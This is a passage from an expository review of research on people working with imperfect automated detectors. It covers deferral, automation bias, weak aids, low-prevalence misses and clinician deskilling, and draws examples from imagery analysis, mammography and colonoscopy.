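A deferral rule changes the mix of cases that people see. In the survey, targets make up 0.2 per cent of all patches but about 2 per cent of those the analyst receives, and the obvious trucks never reach the analyst. Error rates measured on ordinary images may not apply to this harder set. If the analyst's hit rate on it were 80 per cent instead of 95, and the false-alarm rate 15 per cent instead of 5, total harm would rise from 142 to about 234. Deferral would then lose most of its advantage over the software alone, which would give about 256 with its threshold set to minimise total harm.

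Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral can considerably skew the mix of cases people see. They tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.21 per cent of the training images. When set to pass about a tenth of all cases to people, the methods passed on 38 to 48 per cent of the rarer class. That may be sensible, because software often struggles with rare cases, but the researchers also found that a skewed mix can affect people's judgment.

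In one study, 226 people classified 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. When one class was far more common than the other, people were less accurate on that class than people who saw a balanced set, and this held for both classes. Exploratory analyses suggested that participants expected a more even mix and doubted correct answers when one class kept coming up, much as students do when the answer to several exam questions in a row is "C". Trained analysts may be less prone to this doubt than volunteers sorting galaxies, and they could also be told what mix to expect.

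People may also infer something when the software withholds a prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment comparing clinicians' unaided decisions with those they made when an AI withheld its less certain predictions. Withholding these predictions reduced some of the harm from inaccurate AI, but the clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI and undertreated patients as a result. They did so even after confirming they understood that the AI was making no prediction either way about those conditions. Clinicians with previous experience of AI did not show the effect, so training might prevent it.

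The person's accuracy also changes over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. A rule trained on their average performance would send them too many cases late in the morning and perhaps too few early on. Mou and colleagues therefore trained a rule that also accounts for whether the expert's recent answers were right. It was more accurate than standard deferral on everyday photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts were simulated, some based on real people's records.

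Such a rule needs someone to establish quickly whether the analyst was right, but in reconnaissance, confirmation may come weeks later or not at all. The system also gets no data on how the analyst would have done on the images it keeps, so if it stops deferring to a tired analyst, it has no new evidence of recovery. And an analyst who rarely handles certain kinds of image may lose skill at them.

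### Confident mistakes

Deferral can correct only errors in images that the software scores as uncertain. If the software gives a camouflaged launcher a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a target, no rule based on that score will send the image to an analyst. When scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often targets actually appear, they can be used to predict how many such errors will occur, but not which images contain them.

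The accuracy figures that Jain and colleagues report for fact-checking imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences it kept. People who had the quotations were wrong on about 43 of the 280 they received. About three-quarters of the remaining errors were therefore in sentences that no person had checked, so better human raters or better assistance could not have removed them unless the threshold changed.

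In mammography, newer software has not solved this problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a later one. The later version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, the share hardly changed, at 44.5 per cent compared with 45.0. Some interval cancers are not visible at screening, so a lower score isn't always a mistake. But under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the images of more than half of the women with interval cancers, and that radiologist would have seen a score suggesting lower risk.

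An obvious safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the cases the software keeps. This works well for the fact-checking task, where a sample of 100 of the AI's confident verdicts would contain about eight errors, but poorly when targets are rare. In the survey, the software would clear about 9,600 patches, with one or two targets among them. An analyst who spent half an hour checking 500 of those patches at random would have roughly a 6 per cent chance of finding a target.

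## What happens when the automated system is weak

Random checks of this kind suit good software that misses an occasional target. Weaker software misses many targets or buries them in false cues, so the outcome depends on how the analyst treats its cues. In principle, an analyst who knows how unreliable the cues are can give them little weight and do at least as well as without them. Bartlett and McCarley's participants came close to this with an aid that was right 60 per cent of the time, and the sonar operators who switched off their detectors removed the risk of doing worse altogether. But people may do worse with a weak aid than alone, even if they know it is weak, because a cue draws the eye, takes time to check and suggests an answer before they have looked.

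### Boxes on radar images

See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, tested an aid on real radar images, using the errors its software actually made. The images came from US Air Force flights towards a Scud missile launcher in Florida, parked with a similar-looking truck and a communications van on open ground, beside a treeline or among scattered pines. The software drew boxes around the four most suspicious spots in each image. Twelve volunteers looked for the launcher in 180 images, once with the boxes and once without. In a third of the images, all four boxes were wrong.

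Overall, the volunteers found the launcher in 79 per cent of the images with or without boxes, and correct answers took about five and a half seconds either way. But the boxes made them more confident. Among the pines, average confidence rose from 3.1 to 3.8 on a six-point scale, although accuracy went from 63 to 62 per cent.

| What the boxes marked | Open ground | Treeline | Scattered pines | Average |
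|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes (all images) | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four empty spots | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher, truck and two empty spots | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Launcher, truck, van and one empty spot | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that four false boxes are worse than none, because people scored significantly lower with them (71 per cent) than without any boxes (79 per cent). But the 79 per cent covers every image, while the 71 per cent covers only those on which the software failed, which may also be harder for people. The results for open ground suggest that the groups of images did differ. There, people scored 100 per cent with four false boxes and only 86 per cent when the boxes marked all three vehicles, which is hard to explain as an effect of the boxes. The averages could look much the same if the boxes had no effect and the software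 simply succeeded on easier images. Every volunteer saw every image with and without boxes, so the researchers could have compared the two scores on the failed images, but they used the overall unaided average instead.

The finding about confidence is sounder because it comes from comparing the same images. An analyst who feels surer without being more accurate may ask for fewer second opinions, so a weak aid could do harm that accuracy scores for single images don't show.

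### Scouts behind a ridge

*Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) found a large benefit from aids that were often wrong. In a simulator, twelve Apache helicopter pilots rose from behind cover, looked for enemy vehicles with an infrared sensor and sent back a list. They did this by hand and with two kinds of aid, one using infrared alone and the other combining it with radar. Depending on the sensors and the threshold, the aids detected 60 or 90 per cent of the vehicles and gave an average of 0.6 to 19.8 false alarms per scan. They identified the type of vehicle correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

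When the pilots searched by hand, the helicopter was exposed for an average of 258 seconds. With an aid, this fell to between 37 and 61 seconds, because the helicopter scanned the area automatically and then dropped back behind cover, where the pilot reviewed the pictures. The pilots missed 42 of 3,095 vehicles in the whole experiment, and their miss rates did not differ between systems.

Much of this success came from the simulation and the recording rather than the quality of the aids. The simulation gave the pilots ideal infrared conditions, so when they stepped through the recorded frames they could easily recognise vehicles that the aid had missed. The recording also explains most of the reduction in exposure, since a pilot could have reviewed the frames under cover even if the software had marked nothing. The whole task, from first look to finished list, took as long with the infrared-only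 aid as by hand. The aid that also used radar gave fewer false alarms and shortened the task by about 20 per cent.

### False alarms and misses

Two aids that are wrong equally often can affect people in opposite ways. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, which means acting when the machine raises an alarm. An analyst who has opened fifty marked patches in a row and found them empty may skip the next one, even though it contains a truck. Misses mainly reduce reliance, which means not acting or searching when the machine raises no alarm. An analyst who has learned that the software misses trucks will start opening unmarked patches and have less time for other work.

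Chen and Terrence (2008), in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, compared false alarms with misses in a simulated tank. Each of 24 students acted as a gunner looking for ten hostile soldiers along a route, while also handling a robot and answering questions over a speaker. A dot on the screen and a vibrating belt showed the direction of possible targets. For half the students, the aid cued all ten soldiers but also gave eight false alarms. For the others, it cued only two soldiers and gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence also counted ten occasions without a target, so each aid was right 12 times out of 20, or 60 per cent.

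| What the gunner did with the robot | Hostile soldiers found, many false alarms | Hostile soldiers found, many misses |
|---|---|---|
| Watched its video | 78% | 61% |
| Supervised it and checked its pictures | 55% | 53% |
| Drove it by remote control | 64% | 50% |

In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants given perfectly reliable cues found over 80 per cent of the targets. The aid with many false alarms also cued every soldier, so the lower scores suggest that gunners often did not follow up correct cues. The other aid cued only 20 per cent of the soldiers, so gunners using it must have found most of their targets by searching.

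The averages conceal differences between the students, who had rated how well they could focus and switch their attention before the experiment. Those who rated themselves highly did better with the aid that missed soldiers, apparently because they kept searching for themselves, but they complied poorly with the one that gave false alarms. Those with low ratings showed the opposite pattern. They followed the frequent alarms, which led them to the soldiers, but relied too heavily on the aid that was usually silent. Yet both groups reported similar trust in the aids, so operators' stated trust in an aid may not predict how they will use it.

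This may help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Some had found that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, almost independently, while others had found that false alarms reduce both because people lose trust in the whole system. But Chen and Terrence tested only 12 students with each aid. Because no students worked without an aid, the results show how the type of error matters but not whether either aid was worse than none.

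### The 70 per cent claim

Wickens and Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments to find the reliability below which an aid no longer helps. They gave the figure in a 2005 technical report and published the analysis as a journal article in 2007. According to Chen and Terrence, the "cross-over point" was 0.70, below which unreliable automation was worse than none.

Chen and Terrence also report, from the same work, that operators often ignore alerts from aids that are less than about 70 per cent reliable. An operator who ignored every alert without losing time or attention would do as well as one with no aid. The harm must therefore come from alerts that still interrupt the operator, or that the operator sometimes believes.

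See and colleagues had proposed a similar threshold in 1997, based on earlier experiments on target recognition. They thought that aids worked best with a hit rate of at least 70 per cent and no more than four false alarms per image. These measures differ from reliability, which usually means the share of all answers that are right.

Reliability in that sense is a poor measure of how useful an aid is when targets are rare. The weak detector used as a first filter in the 10,000-patch survey would classify only about 37 per cent of the patches correctly, yet it would save the analyst nearly four hours. The number of false alarms also made a large difference in a 1986 radar simulation by Jauer and colleagues, which See and colleagues review. People found 67 per cent of the targets without an aid and the same share with one that gave three false alarms per image. With one false alarm per image,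 they found 90 per cent.

The number of possible answers also matters. In a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. But guessing among seven classes of ship is right only 14 per cent of the time, so an aid that names the class correctly half the time provides useful evidence. See and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Weisgerber and Savage in which people identified ships more accurately with such an aid than without it. A follow-up the next year added time limits, and the benefit at 50 per cent reliability was no longer statistically significant.

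Xu, Ma and colleagues later estimated a lower break-even point, about 55 per cent reliability, in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*. They had people recognise types of vehicle with aids that were 90, 70 or 50 per cent reliable. The 90 per cent aid significantly reduced the time people took and the workload they reported. The 70 per cent aid also helped, while the 50 per cent aid hindered them slightly but not significantly. The aids made people faster but not more accurate overall, so the estimate cannot be compared directly with a break-even point for accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute the speed to an "all-or-none" strategy, which is very different from the careful weighting that would make a weak aid harmless.

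The 70 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable warning that people tend to rely too much on poor aids, but a bad acceptance test for a new detector. An evaluator would learn more by testing the intended users with and without the detector, on images with a realistic share of targets.

### Targets outside the marks

A cue can also affect how people search the rest of the image. Zheng and colleagues (2001) tested this by giving radiologists mammograms with computer marks of varying quality. Kneusel and Mozer (2016) summarise the results in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*. Marks with a hit rate of 90 per cent and an average of one false mark for every two images improved the radiologists' performance. Marks with a lower hit rate or more false marks made it worse, mainly because the radiologists missed more of the unmarked targets.

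Other studies in the same review suggest why. Drew and colleagues (2012) tracked people's eyes as they looked for a letter T among Ls in cloudy images, and found that marks narrowed the area they searched. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) found that people missed twice as many targets when a mark was in the wrong place as when there was no mark. People may examine and reject a false mark, then feel that they have dealt with the image.

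The helicopter pilots also searched less widely with an aid. De Maio and Becker asked them to cover 270 square degrees. In the published sample scans, pilots covered between 150 and more than 400 square degrees by hand, but only between 48 and slightly over 100 with an aid. More than half of the vehicles that pilots missed with an aid had never appeared on their screens, partly because the display made it slow to step through frames in which the aid had found nothing.

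One remedy is to show the system's marks only after a person has read the image. Kneusel and Mozer report that, in a 2004 study by Zheng and colleagues, marks had little effect when they appeared after a radiologist's first reading but did harm when they appeared with the image. The radiologists in MASAI also saw marks only after a first reading. This delay protects people from a weak aid but gives up the time that a good one could save.

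As another remedy, Kneusel and Mozer proposed showing the software's confidence at every point in the image. Their display tints a grey satellite photograph red, more strongly where the classifier rates a target as more likely. To compare this display with ordinary boxes and plain photographs, they asked people recruited online to find branches of McDonald's.

| | Plain photograph | Boxes | Graded colour |
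|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants found, with more tries after a wrong click | 44% | 63% | 71% |
| Restaurants found, with one answer per image | 18% | 29% | 34% |
| d′, with one answer per image | 1.90 | 2.49 | 2.70 |

People with either kind of highlighting did better than people working alone and better than the classifier alone, which had a d′ of about 2.0 to 2.2. The advantage of graded colour over boxes was less certain, since the difference in d′ fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). Both kinds of highlighting also led people to report restaurants more often in photographs that had none.

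Graded colour helped even with restaurants that the classifier scored below 0.5, which the box system left unmarked. The main reason to prefer graded colour is that it gives some help with targets just under the threshold, though it can't help with those the classifier scores near zero. Boxes did not make people miss more of the unboxed restaurants than they missed in plain photographs. This contradicts the medical studies, perhaps because these novices found so few restaurants unaided that boxes could hardly make their searching worse.

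Kneusel and Mozer also tested much weaker simulated classifiers. People had 15 seconds to find ten handwritten 2s in a grid of 100 digits, with highlighting that made likely 2s darker. When the classifier had a d′ of 0.75 (64 per cent accuracy), people had found 54 per cent of the 2s by the halfway point, against 49 per cent without highlighting. The researchers warn that they tried several measures before finding this difference. If the difference holds, an aid below the 70 per cent line can still help when its display shows how uncertain each classification is.

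### Arrows in a headset

Making a cue easier to follow can make its errors more damaging. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 students searched a room for one of 48 small objects built from coloured toy blocks. Each student saw a picture of the object for five seconds, then searched without help or with one of three cues in an augmented-reality headset. The cues were an arrow that pointed to the object as the students turned their heads, a small map of the room with the object marked, and the picture itself, which stayed in view.

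Every cue was correct for half the students, while one in six was wrong for the others. When a cue was wrong, the target was missing from the room and the cue indicated a similar object of a different colour and shape. The instructions warned the second group that the cues might not be reliable and told them how to report that the target was absent.

| Cue | Accuracy when the cue was right | Accuracy when the cue was wrong |
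|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture | 80% | 43% |

Students without a cue were right about 65 per cent of the time. This is only a rough baseline for the wrong cues, because lookalikes are harder and Warden and colleagues did not report unaided accuracy on them separately. Comparing the arrow with the picture is more informative. With a perfect arrow, a person has to check only one object instead of searching through dozens, but still has to compare that object with a memory of the picture. Many students seem to have cut this check short. Those who still had the picture in front of them took longer and caught more of the errors. A wrong map gave almost the same results as a wrong arrow.

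Researchers call this automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to report, because one relies on it. The arrow still helped overall. With one wrong cue in six, average accuracy works out at about 76 per cent, well above 65. A student who always followed the arrow would have scored 83 per cent, so the students' checking lost them more correct answers than it gained, and they still failed to catch most of the wrong cues. An imagery cell could apply the idea behind the picture cue by showing a reference image of a T-72 beside each vehicle the software labels as one.

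### The same wrong cue for everyone

Teams guard poorly against automation bias when all their members see the same cue, even though one member can notice what another has missed. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, had 17 people watch a virtual landscape from a drone and decide whether each object below was a target. A marker around the object turned red if an AI classified it as a target and blue if not. The researchers told participants that the AI was imperfect and to judge for themselves, then simulated teams by combining their separate answers.

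In poor light, individuals were right 84 per cent of the time on average. If their errors had been unrelated, a majority vote of eight such people would have been right nearly 99 per cent of the time. The simulated votes were right 89 per cent of the time. Almost all the failures came from wrong cues:

| | AI cue right | AI cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of two | 92% | 47% |
| Majority vote of eight | 99% | 43% |

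When the cues were wrong, the average individual was right 44 per cent of the time, and a vote among eight people did not help. Voting helps only if most people tend to be right about the image in question, and most had followed the wrong cues. Giving more weight to people who felt more confident raised the team's accuracy to only 54 per cent. Weighting by EEG readings taken around the time the marker appeared raised it to 68 per cent. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that people's visual systems had registered the difference before they followed the cue. The best member of each simulated team still did better, averaging 83 per cent.

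A second experiment, in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), compared an AI that answered at once and was 78 per cent reliable with one that took about 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was 90 per cent reliable. When the AI was wrong, individuals were right 50 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 61 per cent with the slow one. Simulated teams of eight, with votes weighted by response time, were right 74 per cent of the time with the fast AI and 100 per cent with the slow one. The researchers conclude that the delay gave people time to form their own view first, which fits the finding that marks do less harm after a first reading.

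The experiment can't establish this, because speed and reliability changed together. The perfect team score also rests on few images, since an AI that is 90 per cent reliable makes only about 15 mistakes in 150 trials. The two papers describe their 17 participants identically, so these may be the same people. Because the teams were simulated, neither experiment shows whether members who could talk would have corrected one another or made the error more convincing.

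People make some of the same mistakes even without a shared aid. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that in one comparison, three readers of the same item were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. In two other comparisons, they were all wrong 2.7 times as often. The paper also examines two possible causes, shared training and shared information, using records from 1,894 forecasters. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those trained differently. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15 per cent more often than pairs from different teams. An AI cue on every operator's screen is also a shared source of information.

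The obvious remedy is to withhold the cue from some of the people. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. Suppose that each person is right 80 per cent of the time, the AI is right only 60 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. The model's formula gives 83 per cent accuracy, so even this weak AI helps a little. The AI's break-even accuracy is 50 per cent instead of 70. However, the second person has to judge 44 per cent of the cases, and the gain would shrink if the same images misled both people.

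### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Chen and Terrence recommend that designers tell operators what an automated system can and cannot do, so that they trust it to the right degree. Knowing this can help operators decide whether to use an aid and how much weight to give it on average, but it helps less in detecting a particular error. The headset users and drone operators knew that their aids made mistakes, and most still followed the wrong cues.

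An overall accuracy figure may encourage users to follow the system even when it is wrong. A headset user who is right 65 per cent of the time alone, and learns that the arrow is right 83 per cent of the time, has good reason to follow it whenever the two disagree. That produces the most correct answers, but the user then follows every wrong arrow, which may be unacceptable if the arrow is pointing at people. Accuracy figures for specific conditions would help more. A pilot who knows that the software finds nine in ten vehicles on open ground but only half of those under trees can concentrate on searching under the trees.

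An accuracy figure also doesn't stop people from counting shared evidence twice. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the modelled person knows exactly how accurate the AI is and still makes this mistake. For example, if the same shadow makes a shed look like a truck to both the analyst and the software, the analyst may take their agreement as confirmation.

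## What happens when the person is weak

Someone who checks a machine's findings may judge them badly for several reasons. A new analyst lacks skill, and an experienced one may have too little time. Targets may be so rare that the analyst stops expecting them, or long use of the software may have weakened the analyst's ability to work without it. Each cause needs its own remedy, since training won't help an expert who has 3.6 seconds for each target. But the causes are hard to separate in the evidence, because hurried people and unskilled people make many of the same mistakes.

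### Looking for weapons in a crowd

Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, had 120 people search computer-rendered outdoor scenes for anyone holding a weapon. Each scene contained 20 figures, of whom up to three were armed. Observers worked through two 20-minute sessions, with or without help from Faster R-CNN, a neural network that drew red boxes around figures it classified as armed and blue boxes around others. The researchers then split the observers according to whether their hit rate in the first session was above or below the detector's. For the smallest figures, the d′ scores were:

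| | Alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Observers above the detector's hit rate | 2.84 | 3.13 |
| Observers below it | 2.42 | 2.62 |
| Detector | 2.78 | |

Only the stronger observers did better with the detector than the detector did alone. The weaker observers would have scored higher by copying its red boxes. Both groups improved by similar amounts, but the weaker group started 0.36 below the detector and gained only 0.20.

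Lack of skill doesn't fully explain this. An observer with a d′ of 2.42 and a detector with a d′ of 2.78 could have reached about 3.7 together if their errors had been independent, even by giving both judgments equal weight. So the weaker observers either made many of the same mistakes as the detector or combined its evidence badly with their own.

Another reason seems to be that the weaker group used the detector's boxes partly to work faster. Deza and colleagues had told people to get through as many images as possible while staying accurate. With the detector on, the weaker group averaged 9 seconds per image, compared with 14 for the stronger group. The researchers acknowledge that some of the weaker group's apparent lack of skill may have been haste in the first place.

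The study has other weaknesses. The researchers split the observers into stronger and weaker groups afterwards, using the same kind of performance they then compared. When they compared separate groups of observers in the second session, the detector did not significantly change d′, although it significantly reduced false alarms for both stronger and weaker observers.

The detector, Faster R-CNN, is also an old design, published in 2015, and the researchers trained this version on 420 images made from only 20 figures. The stronger observers working alone did only slightly better than it did. A good detector today would probably outperform most of them, as this one outperformed the weaker group in 2019.

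A heavy workload can also make a skilled person the weaker judge, as the radar experiment by Kaza and colleagues suggested. An analyst who starts a shift as the stronger judge may therefore become the weaker one when the images pile up.

### When the machine is the better judge

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in a much larger body of evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is in units of standard deviation. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

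The result depended heavily on which was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments they cite shows both outcomes with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
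| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. Someone who ignored the AI completely would do as well as the better party if that party was the person, but much worse if it was the AI. People who give good advice too little weight, as Bartlett and McCarley's participants did, would also do worse than a better AI. Underusing the AI can't explain the nine-point gain on birds, however, because people had to follow the AI mostly when it was right to achieve that gain.

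The average may be slightly too favourable for target recognition, because tasks that involved choosing among set answers did worse (g = −0.27) than tasks that involved creating something. In most of these decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments gave them separate sub-tasks in advance. These showed a small average gain over the better of the two working alone, but with so few results the gain was not statistically significant.

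Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers and extract the figures. They report 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that included the AI's own performance, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers).

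The update also found that AI improved people's performance more when the AI was stronger than the person. This result compares the combination with people alone, so it doesn't test whether combinations beat the better of the two only when people are stronger. Combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, which is encouraging for shared perception. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and the researchers treat this finding as exploratory.

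A person who is less accurate than the system overall can still be useful if the system chooses well which cases to give them, as it did for the fact-checkers recruited by Jain and colleagues. That worked because the AI's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, and because people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on the sentences the AI was unsure about.

### Searchers who seldom find anything

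Even an expert with enough time may become a weak judge when targets are rare, a problem psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did.

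Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a breast-screening clinic. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases had cancer.

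| | In the clinic, about 1% with cancer | In the session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly reported | 20% | 27% |

Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. So the signs were visible, at least to someone who expected to find them.

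The usual explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which searchers change two thresholds. They demand more evidence before calling something a target, and they may give up sooner. A stricter criterion makes sense when targets are rare and misses and false alarms are equally bad, but not when a miss is much worse.

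The figures suggest that the radiologists were also worse at telling cancers from other cases in the clinic, where their d′ was about 1.4, compared with 1.8 in the session. If their d′ had stayed at 1.8 and they had only shifted their criterion enough to cut false reports from 27 to 20 per cent, they would have missed about 17 per cent of the cancers instead of 30. This calculation is rough because the difference in false reports was not statistically significant. The radiologists also knew that the session was an experiment, and they may have been more hurried or distracted in the clinic.

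Distraction may partly explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. Such lapses would reduce d′, which a stricter criterion alone need not do.

Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people became stricter when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, this shift was much smaller or absent. In some tasks where people sort items one at a time, those without feedback even start to put doubtful items in the rare category. The volunteers who sorted galaxies also made more mistakes on the common class. An analyst who rarely learns what was in a patch may therefore be less affected than someone in a laboratory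 who is told after every image that it was empty.

### How a filter changes what the person sees

A machine filter changes how often the person comes across a target. In the 10,000-patch survey, targets make up 0.2 per cent of all patches but 8 per cent of the marked ones, so an analyst who checks only marked patches should notice targets more easily. Among the unmarked patches, the share falls to 0.02 per cent, or one in 4,900, so anyone assigned to look there for what the software missed would have a far harder job than the radiologists.

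Better software makes this second search even less rewarding, because the software misses fewer targets. It can also make checking the marked patches a low-prevalence task. When 2,000 of the 10,000 patches contain targets, 92 per cent of the software's cues are correct, so an analyst whose main job is to catch wrong cues is looking for the other 8 per cent. If the software improved until 99 per cent of its cues were correct, wrong cues would be as rare as cancers were in the clinic.

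This is an inference from experiments in which researchers, not filters, set the share of targets. A wrong cue may stand out more than a small tumour, but it also comes with a label for what the analyst is supposed to see.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into longer periods without feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

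It may be more practical to delay the cues until people have searched the image, which is also a remedy for weak aids. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that delaying the cues reduced misses overall without increasing false alarms, compared with showing them immediately. Letting people choose whether to see the cues worked less well because few of them asked.

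### Colonoscopy without the AI

Using the aid may make people weaker. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, doctors worked with or without the software depending on the date. The researchers counted how many colonoscopies found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

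| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in unaided work was statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They had found adenomas more often before they had the AI than they did afterwards, with or without its help. A comparison limited to the later months would leave this out and make the AI look helpful, at 25.3 per cent with it against 22.4 per cent without.

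The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier and hurried their examinations, which could explain the fall. The researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, when most of the inspection takes place.

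The patients in the two periods may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the larger share of men in the later period should have raised detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, still thinks some differences probably remained, and that it is unclear whether chance alone determined who was examined without AI in the later months. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would happen if those rates had been unusually high by luck. The average number of advanced adenomas found did not change.

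A Norwegian study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
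| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the aid, but that doesn't rule out a smaller loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of roughly five points. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their improvement over about a year and a half could have hidden some harm from the aid. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

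Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The Polish doctors may have become less watchful while they were used to having help, without losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. An imagery cell would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever its software failed for a day.

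In Norway, only the less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps while using AI, which fits the idea that an aid helps weak performers most. But *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of the same product, found a significant gain among experts but not among non-experts, so experience alone doesn't predict who will benefit.

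### Measuring the person's influence

A person can also come to matter less simply because the machine has improved, even with the final say over every decision. Douer and Meyer calculate their measure of an operator's influence from entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain an outcome is:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's decision to engage or not, Y is the machine's classification, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty left in X once Y is known. The score ranges from 0, when the classification fully determines the decision, to 1, when the two are independent.

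Suppose the software classifies one object in five as a target. Three operators who all have full authority to overrule it might score as follows:

| Share of "targets" the operator engages | Share of other objects the operator engages | Decisions that differ from the software's | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 6% | 42% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 7% |
| 99.95% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.2% |

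Douer and Meyer prove that a rational operator's score falls steadily as the machine's d′ rises. Whether the operator must approve each engagement or can only stop it makes no difference in their model, because the same evidence leads to the same choice. A weak operator can still have a high score if the machine is even weaker. When both are equally good, the score ranges from about 40 to 80 per cent in their examples, and it is highest when both are poor.

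Douer and Meyer distinguish this causal influence from a person's assigned role. A commander may be answerable for every strike, or a doctor for every diagnosis, yet almost never change the result. Douer and Meyer warn that organisations may blame people for harm they did little to cause.

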